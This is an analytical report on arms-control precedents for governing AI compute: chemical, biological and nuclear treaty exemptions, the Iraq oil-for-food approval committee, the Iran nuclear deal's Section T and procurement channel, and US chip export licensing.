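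Fourteen countries declared 97 chemical weapons plants. They destroyed 74, and five of the countries converted the other 23. According to an undated NACWC page, seven of the converted plants remain under monitoring. Inspectors visited two converted plants in Libya in 2024, and the OPCW's annual report mentions no problem at either.

The record is good, but the task was easier than monitoring a working data centre. The owners had already given up their weapons programmes and mostly wanted to keep useful factories. Inspectors knew which buildings to watch. The original members also had to finish their conversions by 2003, so new requests couldn't continue for decades. Most importantly, the owners destroyed the equipment that made the factories dangerous, and inspectors only had to check that nobody replaced it.

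A data centre has no such specialised equipment. The nearest equivalent would be the fast connections between groups of chips. But an owner could reconnect the cables much faster than a chemical company could rebuild a nerve-agent production line, so the inspectors would have to stay.

### The law-enforcement exemption

The purpose rule has caused more trouble where no numerical limit backs it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas, but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. Members must declare which agents they hold, but not how much, and the OPCW doesn't routinely inspect the stocks. By the end of 2024, 137 countries had declared such agents.

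Members have long disagreed about what else the exemption permits. Article II refers to "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" suggests that police may use toxic chemicals for purposes other than riot control. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. This could be lawful under a broad reading of the exemption if the type and quantity of gas suited the operation, but a narrower reading allows police to use on people only agents whose effects soon disappear. National laws can add their own interpretations. The American statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, counts capital punishment as law enforcement.

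In December 2021, nineteen years after the Moscow theatre siege, the Conference of the States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that the treaty's exemption for law enforcement does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The Conference could not reach consensus, so it held a vote, in which Russia and China opposed the decision.

The exemption also means that most governments stock a chemical that is banned in war. In 2024 Ukraine asked the OPCW to examine an incident near the front line. Two laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade shell and in soil from a trench. Ukraine had collected the samples, and the tests could not show who fired the grenade. The results do suggest that a chemical police may lawfully hold was used in fighting.

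By September 2019, OPCW investigators had identified 18 incidents of likely or confirmed chemical weapons use in Syria, 13 of them involving chlorine. Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because it is needed worldwide for water treatment and industry. The attacks were still illegal under the convention's purpose rule, but inspectors had no declared stock of chlorine to count beforehand.

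Syria also hid part of its older weapons programme. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it amended its declaration 20 times in response to inspectors' questions, adding a production plant and four research sites. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors had raised were still open. President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown that December, and the new government let inspectors in. Over 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, according to the OPCW (2026). Syria regained its OPCW voting rights in July 2026, partly because it was willing to destroy stockpiles the old government had hidden, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

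The Assad government misused an ordinary chemical that had no quantity limit, and it kept prohibited weapons that it did not declare. Neither violation relied on the one-tonne allowance for Schedule 1 chemicals, so tightening that exemption would not have prevented them.

### The biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has a very similar purpose rule. Article I bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, for example with a vaccine. The convention sets no numerical limits, creates no inspectorate and requires no declarations of permitted work. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

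The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation it created soon afterwards that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Some of its sites did make civilian products, while scientists at others prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Tanks used to grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, so the Soviet Union could plausibly say that the buildings and much of the equipment were for civilian work.

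In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and no outside inspector had the right to investigate. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and saw signs of weapons work, which their hosts denied. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

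*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements for lessons about AI. It concludes that the lack of verification undermined the biological treaty and that the treaty relied too much on countries reporting on themselves. The Soviet case supports these conclusions, but it doesn't show that inspectors would have stopped the programme. The Soviet leadership wanted the weapons before it signed, and some officials apparently believed that the Americans were secretly making them too. A government with that motive might have deceived inspectors for years, as Syria did.

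Biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory could turn a legal sample into a dangerous stock within days or weeks. A limit in kilograms would protect much less than it does for sarin. Inspectors might still have slowed the Soviet programme and made it more expensive, because large plants are hard to disguise from frequent visitors. The 1991 visits raised serious suspicions within days.

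Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in the mid-1990s. The text their chairman proposed in 2001 would have required governments to declare their biological defence work and some industrial sites. It would also have allowed visits to some of the declared facilities and short-notice investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and that its inspections would expose defence and company secrets.

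Both complaints can be true of a dual-use site, even though they sound contradictory. A visitor to a vaccine factory might learn a valuable production method and still be unable to tell whether the factory had ever made a weapon. The same could happen to an inspector who read the carmaker's training code.

Technical doubts were only one reason the talks failed. The new Bush administration was sceptical of multilateral arms treaties in general, and American drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits. Some developing countries wanted looser export controls in return for accepting inspections. It isn't certain that the other governments would have agreed on the text, but the United States ended the negotiations, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

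### Peaceful nuclear explosions

For about three decades, governments also tried to keep an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to use them to dig canals, release natural gas and create underground storage. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred, including several to put out burning gas wells.

Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Article II forbids these countries to build nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", so a nuclear power would supply and set off the device for them, under international observation and at a price that excluded research costs. Because the drafters accepted that an explosive for digging a canal is in practice also a bomb, they allowed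 the service but kept the devices in the hands of countries that already had them. Governments never concluded the detailed agreement that Article V called for, so its procedures remained untested.

India, which had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert in May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied on the condition that India use it for peaceful purposes. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful, but the original agreement didn't say so, and India relied on the ambiguity. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test. India openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

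India had fought a war with China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb two years later. A clearer agreement might have kept Canadian plutonium out of India's device, but it would not have removed these reasons for wanting one. Calling the test peaceful mainly reduced the diplomatic damage to India.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same ambiguity in a treaty they signed in July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT, but expressly excluded explosions for peaceful purposes. Either country could therefore have tested a larger weapon and claimed that the explosion was for a peaceful purpose, such as digging a canal.

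A second treaty, signed in May 1976, closed that gap by limiting each individual peaceful explosion to the same 150 kilotons. A group set off within seconds of one another could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could identify each explosion and measure its yield. For groups above 150 kilotons, the country conducting them had to admit observers from the other country with their own measuring equipment. Each country also had to give advance notice of the purpose, place and planned yield of every peaceful explosion. An agreed statement added that testing a new explosive did not count as a peaceful use, so the two countries could do it only at their weapons test sites.

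This was a clever way to support a purpose rule. Observers could not look inside the device, but they didn't need to, because a false claim of peaceful purpose no longer allowed a larger explosion than a declared weapons test did. However, the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the Americans had given up peaceful explosions and the Soviets had carried out their last one, in 1988. The observers therefore never had to monitor an explosion under the treaty, and the scheme is evidence of what two rivals would accept on paper.

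The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 removed the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. Article I bans any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion". China had wanted to keep the exemption but gave way in the final months of the talks. In return, it got a clause in Article VIII that lets a review conference, ten years after the treaty takes effect, consider allowing peaceful explosions again. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and any amendment would have to rule out military benefits. The treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

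Because there is no exemption for peaceful explosions, monitoring stations only have to detect an explosion and establish that it was nuclear, not what it was for. Advocates of a strict compute cap want the same advantage, but governments would lose much more by banning large medical models than they did by giving up peaceful explosions. The gas those explosions released was radioactive, the public disliked them, and conventional methods were usually cheaper.

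### Comparing the three cases

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Peaceful nuclear explosions (1976 treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the treaty measured | Schedule 1 stocks, production and equipment; no amounts for tear gas or chlorine | Nothing | Explosive yield |
| Who inspected | The OPCW | Nobody | The other country, for large groups |
| What went wrong | Hidden Syrian weapons; chlorine attacks; the dispute over law enforcement | A large secret Soviet programme | The treaty came too late to be used; India had already exploited the peaceful label |
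| Other causes | The Syrian civil war; for most members, little military need for the weapons | Soviet motives; germs that multiply | Few economic benefits; India's rivalry with China |

The chemical and biological treaties have very similar rules about purpose, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Comparing them is the closest thing to a natural experiment on inspections, though a poor one, because the treaties began under different conditions. The great powers had largely lost interest in chemical weapons by the 1990s, whereas the Soviet leadership of the 1970s thought biological weapons were worth a great deal of money and risk. An AI agreement would probably begin in conditions more like those of the biological treaty, since the United States and China both regard advanced AI as a source of military and economic power.

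A comparison within the chemical treaty is more informative, because the members and the inspectorate are the same. The exemption with numerical limits and declared buildings has produced few disputes, while the one that relies on purpose alone took 19 years to clarify. Even here, the difference has other causes. Governments defend the exemptions they use, and nearly every police force wants tear gas, while almost nobody needs sarin.

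### Where the comparison with computing fails

This difference in demand is the main obstacle to copying Schedule 1 for computing. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An undeclared tonne of sarin is sufficient evidence of a violation, but an inspector who finds 2,000 chips needs further evidence.

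A low limit on nerve agents has almost no effect on hospitals, but limiting FLOP in the same way would stop a carmaker's driving model as well as chatbots. Computing is therefore closer to chlorine than to sarin, and the Chemical Weapons Convention protects people from chlorine mainly by punishing its use as a weapon after the fact.

Inspectors would also have far more to cover. In 2024 the OPCW visited 11 of 28 Schedule 1 facilities, or each one about every two and a half years at that rate. It visited 137 of the 4,441 ordinary chemical plants open to inspection under the treaty's broadest category, a rate of one visit per plant every 32 years. That may be enough for a paint factory, but someone could train a forbidden model in a data centre between visits and leave no chemical residue to sample, so inspectors would depend on meters and records made at the time.

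Rules for AI would also become outdated faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical treaty's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months. They add that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate might therefore lose the people best able to recognise a disguised training run.

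The Schedule 1 rules could still suit a small class of AI work that has few legitimate users, such as safety research on models trained to attack computer systems. Most hospitals and carmakers would never need to do such work. An agreement could confine it to one declared facility in each country, with a national ceiling on the facility's chips and annual FLOP. It could also require 180 days' notice before the facility opened and inspectors on site. The arrangement would protect against theft less well than the chemical rules do, because a thief can copy a whole model at once but gets only as much sarin as he takes.

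## Approval bodies for dual-use goods and activities in Iraq and Iran

A compute agreement like MIRI's would need many decisions about individual cases, whereas the chemical weapons treaty needs few, because a government that stays within its one-tonne limit does not need permission. Someone would have to read the carmaker's application, decide whether the model is acceptable, and answer before the carmaker abandons the application. Rival governments have twice set up bodies to make similar decisions about dual-use goods. A committee of the UN Security Council ruled on Iraq's imports from 1990 to 2003, and a Joint Commission ruled on some of Iran's imports and activities under the 2015 nuclear deal. Both worked mainly by consensus, as the council above the CTB would.

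### The committee that approved Iraq's imports

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in Resolution 661. It created the 661 Committee, with the same 15 member states as the Council, to run the ban. The Council later promised to end the embargo on Iraqi oil once Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Inspections took longer than expected, and living conditions in Iraq deteriorated sharply.

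In response, the Council set up the oil-for-food programme, which began in December 1996. Katzman's report for the US Congress, *Iraq* (2003), describes it as a temporary and limited exception to the embargo. Iraq could sell oil, but buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and Iraq could use its share only for civilian goods that the UN had cleared.

An Iraqi ministry chose a foreign supplier and agreed a contract. The supplier's government sent the contract to the UN, whose staff checked the paperwork and passed it to the Committee. Members had two days to object to food or medicine and seven for other goods. If nobody objected, the purchase could go ahead.

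Any member could also place a contract on hold indefinitely. The American representative asked agencies in Washington whether Iraq could put the goods to military use. Members often cited possible dual use or missing technical specifications. In one week in May, apparently in 2001, the Committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and put another 24, worth $238 million, on hold, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The new holds included diesel locomotives and a single electricity contract worth $147 million.

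This power came from the Committee's decision, at its second meeting in August 1990, to act only by consensus. *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005), the report of an independent inquiry, found no clear explanation for this decision in the minutes. The Security Council can act with nine votes out of 15, provided no permanent member uses its veto. A temporary member, which has no veto in the Council, could therefore block a shipment of pumps in the Committee.

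In practice, the United States placed nearly all the holds. By February 2002 the value of goods on hold had reached a record $5.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002). In late June it was more than $5.4 billion, across 2,202 applications, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002). The programme had delivered just under $25 billion worth of goods in its first six years, so the goods on hold were worth more than a fifth as much as those delivered.

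The Council had already tried to reduce the Committee's work. From March 2000 it let UN staff clear listed kinds of food, educational goods, medical supplies and farm equipment without the Committee's approval, and it later added water, housing and electricity supplies to the lists. The value of the holds kept rising, partly because the Council had also removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales, which let Iraq order more.

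Contracts piled up mainly because a government could place a hold with almost no consequences for itself, and the hold lasted until that government chose to lift it. Slow replies from diplomats mattered less, since silence counted as consent.

The United States and Britain had a serious reason for caution, because UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In the meantime, the UN staff who monitored the distribution of civilian goods also checked how Iraq used dual-use imports, but they were not trained as weapons inspectors. Katzman says that this led the two governments to scrutinise such goods closely and place many holds on them. Without inspectors to tag a pump and check on it later, it might disappear, so the loss of monitoring made the exemption much narrower.

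Some holds affected patients. The UN report of November 2002 attributed shortages of reagents and of drugs given before anaesthesia to Committee members' dual-use concerns. It also attributed hospital shortages to the Iraqi government ordering too little medicine, so the Committee was only one cause.

### Kickbacks that the Committee did not stop

The same consensus rule made it hard for the Committee to act against fraud. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that between 1997 and 2002 the Iraqi government collected $4.4 billion in surcharges on oil sales and illicit charges on imports, and made another $5.7 billion by smuggling oil.

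Iraq collected its charges on imports through inflated contracts. A supplier selling $10 million worth of goods would write a contract for $11 million. The UN account paid the full price, and the supplier passed the extra million to an Iraqi bank account abroad. The Council had allowed Iraq to choose its own suppliers, so Iraqi officials could reject a company that refused to pay.

An Arabic newspaper in London reported demands for such payments in November 1997. In November 2000, Iraq's trade minister openly asked exhibitors at a Baghdad trade fair for 10 per cent. French officials told him that this was illegal and warned French companies. The Committee first discussed the payments at a formal meeting the following month, but the trade fair incident did not come up.

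In February 2001 a UN official told the Committee that his office had received no formal complaints from any government's mission. Volcker and colleagues found that the office had received complaints about kickbacks, some in writing. When Britain asked for a report in March, Russia replied that the office had no capacity to investigate.

Any member could stop a shipment by objecting, but the Committee could act on a corrupt contract only if all 15 members agreed. Its rules required it to investigate only violations involving illegal arms. Its chairman had little authority, and one former chairman called the role his "most miserable". Several members also had companies that traded with Iraq, which gave them a reason to avoid discussing corruption.

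Secrecy made it easier for the Committee not to act. It held 247 formal meetings between 1990 and 2003, and Volcker and colleagues found no sign that any were open to the public. The Committee kept no regular record of its informal meetings, where members spoke more freely.

The Committee therefore failed in two ways that a single reform could not easily fix. Reducing the power to object would have released more pumps and medicines, but exposing inflated prices would have required investigators who could act on what they found.

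### The Goods Review List

By 2001 governments in the region were openly ignoring the sanctions, and sympathy for ordinary Iraqis was growing. The new Bush administration proposed "smart sanctions", which would loosen controls on civilian goods in return for stricter action against smuggling. Iraq's neighbours resisted the smuggling controls, but the Council unanimously adopted the rules on civilian goods in Resolution 1409 on 14 May 2002. The United States, which had placed most of the holds, gave up some of its power to do so when the sanctions system was losing support.

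The reform reversed the starting point. Until then, the Committee could hold any contract outside the exempt categories. From then on, it would see only contracts that contained something on the Goods Review List, a published document of about 300 pages that described dual-use items. The text reproduced in *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List* (2002) sets out the procedure:

1. The supplier's government submits an application with full technical specifications. UN staff register it within 10 working days.
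2. Experts from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq, have 10 working days to check it against the list. If they do nothing, the application counts as approved.
3. If the experts find no listed or military item, the sale goes ahead without the Committee. Military goods remain forbidden.
4. If they find a listed item, they explain why in writing. The applicant has 10 working days to supply new technical information and ask them to reconsider. Their second decision is final.
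5. The Committee then has 10 working days to approve the item, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or ask for more information. Silence again means approval.
6. If the Committee refuses, it has to give an explanation. The applicant has 30 working days to petition with new information, and the Committee must answer within five.

Reviewing an unlisted item should therefore take no more than four weeks, and a listed one no more than eight, if nobody asks for more information or a second review. Suppliers could also split a contract so that one listed pump did not delay the other goods.

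The experts made the technical judgment of whether an item matched the list. If it did, the Committee decided whether Iraq should have it anyway, which was a political question. On request, UN staff would also advise the Committee on how refusal would affect civilians and how likely Iraq was to divert the item. Under the old rules, a member could consider the military risk without considering the harm refusal might do to civilians.

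### What changed after the reform

UN staff began registering applications under the new rules on 1 July 2002. By the end of October, the experts had found listed items in only 108 applications, or 3.3 per cent of those they had reviewed. Most of the items were heavy vehicles, but others included veterinary vaccines, respirators and corrosion-resistant pumps. According to the UN report, processing times were well within the deadlines.

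The old holds provide a better test, because the experts looked again at contracts that governments had already stopped. They reassessed 1,847 of them:

| Result | Applications | Share of those reassessed |
|---|---|---|
| No listed item, so UN staff approved them | 760 | 41 per cent |
| Contained a listed item | 83 | 4 per cent |
| Experts asked for more information | 1,006 | 54 per cent |

(The three numbers add up to slightly more than the total.) The UN released medicines, laboratory supplies, water-treatment equipment and generators, among other goods. Two-fifths of the contracts thus contained nothing that the Council, including the United States, had thought worth listing. The original holds may still have been reasonable, since some members may have wanted a longer list and some suppliers may have sent better specifications by 2002.

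More than half of the reassessed contracts were still waiting, now because the experts had asked the supplier for details. If the supplier didn't answer within 90 days, the application moved to the back of the queue, and after another 90 days it lapsed. The reform had replaced many indefinite holds with requests that had a deadline, so suppliers at least knew what to do.

The new procedure did not cover goods that Iraq could buy outside the oil-for-food account. The Committee's members continued to judge those purchases using their own experts. According to the UN report, this appeared to have produced many unnecessary holds, which members rarely lifted later. The same governments behaved differently under the two procedures, although the purchases may also have differed.

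Faster approval did not always speed up delivery. Iraqi oil exports had fallen, partly because of a dispute over illegal surcharges, and by the end of October there was no money for 1,552 approved contracts worth almost $3 billion.

The Council also had to keep the list up to date. In December 2002 it revised the biological, chemical and missile entries by 13 votes to none, with Russia and Syria abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002). Syria could have blocked the change if the decision had been made under the Committee's consensus rule. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1454 (2002)* also made some entries depend on quantity, such as doses of atropine, a drug that treats nerve-agent poisoning, so that a hospital could buy its normal supply but an order large enough to protect an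 army would need review.

The American-led invasion of March 2003 ended the experiment after less than a year. Investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in Iraq, but this is weak evidence that the list worked, because Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons long before 2002. The record strongly suggests that technical staff could sort applications quickly, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the new rules would have stopped a determined buyer.

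### Section T of the Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), concluded in July 2015, used an approval body for activities as well as goods. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A Joint Commission supervised the deal, with one member from each of the eight parties: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

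Making nuclear material is only one part of building a bomb. Section T deals with another part, the work of designing a device that will explode properly. Its single paragraph, in the text attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, has four clauses:

| Clause | Activity or equipment | Use in a weapons programme | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82.1 | Computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices | Testing a design without exploding it | Banned |
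| 82.2 | Multi-point explosive detonation systems suitable for a nuclear device | Setting off explosives at many points at once, to squeeze the core evenly | Banned unless the Commission approves a non-nuclear purpose and the work is subject to monitoring |
| 82.3 | Streak cameras, framing cameras and flash X-ray cameras suitable for developing a nuclear device | Recording an explosion that lasts millionths of a second | The same exemption |
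| 82.4 | Explosively driven neutron sources and specialised materials for them | Starting the chain reaction at the right moment | Banned |

The bans cover developing and acquiring these things as well as using them. Clauses 82.2, 82.3 and 82.4 also cover making them.

The drafters allowed exemptions only where they could expect an ordinary use. Oil exploration laboratories use multi-point detonation systems, and engineers use high-speed cameras to study many kinds of explosions, but a country that has promised never to build a nuclear weapon has little reason to simulate one. Clause 82.1 bans a kind of computing defined by its purpose. An inspector would have to find the program or its results, because the computer itself might look like any other.

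The exemption requires approval and monitoring as well as a non-nuclear purpose. If an Iranian oil laboratory wanted a detonation system suitable for a bomb, the Commission would have to approve it, and the laboratory would have to accept monitoring. The rule covers only equipment "suitable" for a bomb, so a camera too slow to be useful in weapons work would need no approval.

EEAS's *JCPOA Annex IV*, the part of the deal that governs the Commission, requires consensus for these approvals but sets no deadline or criteria, and it does not treat silence as consent. Any member could therefore have blocked the oil laboratory for any reason. Section T has no expiry date, although neighbouring limits last 10 to 25 years.

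The Commission's work was confidential unless the Commission decided otherwise. An outsider therefore could not tell from the lack of a public announcement whether Iran had asked for an approval or whether the Commission had refused one.

### The 2017 dispute over who could verify it

Section T requires monitoring of exempt work but does not name the monitor. It also has no equivalent of the sentence in Section S, immediately before it, that says Iran will give the IAEA access to verify its work on separating uranium isotopes. This omission became important in 2017, when the Trump administration was deciding whether to stay in the deal.

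In August of that year the IAEA reported that it was continuing to verify Iran's commitments, including those in Section T. In September its Director General, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" and that more clarification from the parties would help. He added that Russia had a different view. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, accused some countries of shielding Iran from inspections and called a deal without inspections an empty promise.

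Jarrett Blanc of the Carnegie Endowment, who had worked on implementing the deal at the US State Department, thought the alarm was unjustified. In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017), he points out that nobody had credibly accused Iran of doing the forbidden work. The dispute was about the IAEA's powers. Blanc argues that the agency plainly had a mandate, because the Security Council had asked it to verify Iran's nuclear-related commitments and Section T was one of them.

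Blanc reports that the agency believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work with its existing powers under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do. For the rest, it could use the deal's special procedure for access to suspicious sites. None of the difficult cases had arisen by October 2017.

Russia's objection went beyond this deal. According to Blanc, Russia had long worried that the IAEA would extend its work into disarmament, and it did not want the agency to develop new tools specifically for Section T. He expected Russia to cooperate more on a specific, well-supported suspicion than on a general rule.

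The IAEA's technical managers reportedly wanted Iran to declare, as a baseline, any past work and existing equipment that Section T now covered, and wanted the parties to agree on detailed specifications for the equipment. Blanc opposed both requests. He thought Iran's declaration would be incomplete and misleading, and that a list of specifications might in effect license equipment just below the limits. He preferred to let the agency investigate case by case.

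The opposite approach worked in Iraq, where a detailed list made decisions faster and more predictable. This is partly because the tasks differed. Iraq's suppliers sent in thousands of applications and needed to know in advance which goods would cause trouble, while an inspector pursuing a suspicion in Iran needed freedom to ask about anything odd. But an exemption also depends on people applying for it, and the oil laboratory could not know whether its camera required approval until someone defined "suitable". A published list for applicants, with a separate power to investigate unlisted equipment, would have met much of Blanc's concern.

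His legal argument is persuasive but depends on reading several documents together. One sentence in Section T naming the IAEA as the monitor would have prevented much of the dispute, if Russia had agreed to it in 2015.

### Iran's procurement channel

The deal covered imports in much more detail. A state that wanted to sell Iran nuclear equipment, or dual-use goods for a nuclear or other civilian purpose, had to send a proposal through the Security Council to the Joint Commission. The proposal had to describe the item, name the seller and buyer, and include an Iranian certificate stating how and where the buyer would use it.

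A Procurement Working Group then considered the proposal. The EU coordinated the group, but only the seven participating states, including Iran, made decisions. They had 20 working days to accept or reject a proposal, and any of them could ask for another 10. If all seven agreed, or if nobody had objected after 30 working days, the group recommended approval.

A single objection was enough to stop the proposal at this stage. Two members could then refer it to the full Commission, which had 10 working days to decide by consensus. The objecting state could object again there, so a referral was useful mainly as a chance to persuade that state to drop its objection.

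The Security Council made the final decision, but the Commission's recommendation took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Such a resolution needed nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could block the rejection of a sale that the Commission had agreed to. The whole procedure was meant to take no more than 40 working days, or 50 after a referral.

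States could block a proposal in the channel just as they could in the old 661 Committee, but they had much less power to delay it. An American objection ended the proposal within weeks, and the seller could then change the specifications or look for another customer, whereas under the Iraqi system the seller might have waited for years.

The channel also provided for checks after delivery. The IAEA could visit the places where Iran intended to use equipment made specially for nuclear work. For dual-use goods, Iran had to let the exporting state verify their use, and the Commission could send experts to help. This was a sensible way to share the work, but it relied on the exporting state, which might check less thoroughly if it wanted more exports.

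Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in the channel's first several years, and most succeeded. By comparison, UN staff processed 4,070 applications for Iraq in four months. Many companies avoided Iran because they feared American sanctions, especially after 2018, so the low volume does not show how the channel would have handled normal trade.

### Confidential exemptions

The Commission also decided how to interpret the limits on Iran's own programme. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported that the Commission had secretly granted Iran several exemptions before the deal took full effect that January. The deal allowed Iran 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, but the Commission had reportedly agreed not to count some material in waste or other forms from which it would be hard to recover. It had also reportedly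 let Iran keep 19 hot cells, shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, that were larger than the deal's limit of six cubic metres.

The institute's president, David Albright, objected that the exemptions appeared to favour Iran and that the public knew nothing about them. American officials replied that the Commission had not loosened Iran's commitments and that dealing with such questions was its job.

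The officials had a good case for the hot cells, because Annex IV expressly allows the Commission to approve larger ones at Iran's request. Their case for the uranium was more doubtful. Excluding waste that would be hard to turn back into usable material was probably harmless, but it changed what the 300-kilogram limit meant. That December, the parties had the IAEA publish a set of the Commission's decisions, including those on the uranium, which let other governments examine the reasoning almost a year after the decisions had taken effect. If the Commission had published them in January with the sensitive details removed, critics could still have objected to the uranium decisions, but not to secrecy.

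### How the arrangement ended

The deal failed for reasons other than its approval procedures. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, mainly because he thought the deal's limits were too weak and expired too soon, and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. In August Britain, France and Germany told the Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the deal.

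Resolution 2231 also set a default for such a complaint, under which the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning by themselves. The Council failed to adopt one, and the sanctions returned at the end of September 2025. Under Resolution 2231, their return also ended the Council's role in the procurement channel.

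Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid and treated the resolution as having expired on 18 October 2025, as scheduled. The parties therefore no longer agreed on which UN rules governed sales to Iran or who could approve those sales. A veto in the Council could not stop the automatic return of sanctions, but governments that opposed their return could still refuse to enforce them.

### The choices in designing an approval body

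The four procedures combined the same few features differently:

| | Iraq before the 2002 reform | Iraq after it | Iranian imports | Section T activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Governments | UN and IAEA experts | Governments | Governments |
| If nobody answers | Approved | Approved | Approved | No rule |
| If one government objects | Indefinite hold | Can block listed items only | Proposal normally fails within weeks | No approval |
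| What others could learn | Closed meetings | Published list; applicants received reasons | Confidential, with reports to the Council every six months | Confidential |

The Joint Commission used majority voting to avoid deadlock in one area, disputes about inspectors' access. Five of its eight members could settle such a dispute, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a decision. The members still needed consensus to approve sensitive work and imports. This distinction makes sense because a majority can safely demand more information, but a government outvoted on a dangerous export may leave the agreement.

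If consensus has to stay, the duration and scope of objections matter a great deal. The Iraqi reform kept the Committee's voting rule but reduced the number of contracts that members could stop and required them to explain refusals. Both the old and new systems treated silence as approval, so that rule contributed less than it might seem.

The right default for an unanswered application also depends on which mistake does more harm. An application for a water pump should probably succeed, because delay hurts civilians and inspectors can check the pump later. But Section T reasonably gave Iran no right to a weapons-related detonation system merely because the Commission was slow.

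Expert review worked in Iraq because the experts had a narrow question to answer. Governments had already argued over what belonged on the list, so the experts only had to check whether an item, such as a pump, matched its description. Asking them whether Iraq could safely have the pump would have drawn them into the political dispute. Independent experts are only part of the protection against capture, as the kickbacks show. If nobody checks the payments or investigates complaints, an applicant may not need to influence the reviewers.

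An AI approval body could use this division of work for the carmaker. Member governments would publish a list of features that require political review, such as large amounts of computer code in the training data, and would update it by majority vote every few months. Technical staff would have 10 working days to check the application against the list. If the carmaker's model had no listed features, its run could go ahead under monitoring. If it had any, the governments would have another 20 working days to decide, and any government that objected would have to explain why in writing. If they didn't decide in time, the run should be refused, because a trained model is much easier to copy than a water pump. The carmaker should be able to appeal with new information. The body would publish each decision without the carmaker's secrets, and a separate office would investigate bribery and false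 declarations. The list would be the hardest part to get right, because researchers still disagree about which features of a training run predict a dangerous model, whereas experts already understood the military uses of the physical goods on the Iraqi list.

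## Conditional permission to buy AI chips under export controls

Whereas the bodies that ruled on goods for Iraq and Iran acted for many governments at once, the United States alone gives most of the permissions to buy AI chips. It controls sales of the most advanced chips, even those made in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology, and it lets some foreign buyers have them on conditions. These permissions are national licences, sometimes issued as part of a bilateral deal, and are not based on a treaty, but they are the nearest thing to a working system of monitored exemptions for compute.

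### How a conditional licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and for which destinations. For the riskiest destinations, it presumes denial, so an applicant has to show why BIS should make an exception. It judges applications for other destinations case by case, without that presumption. MIRI's draft uses similar presumptions for chip transfers.

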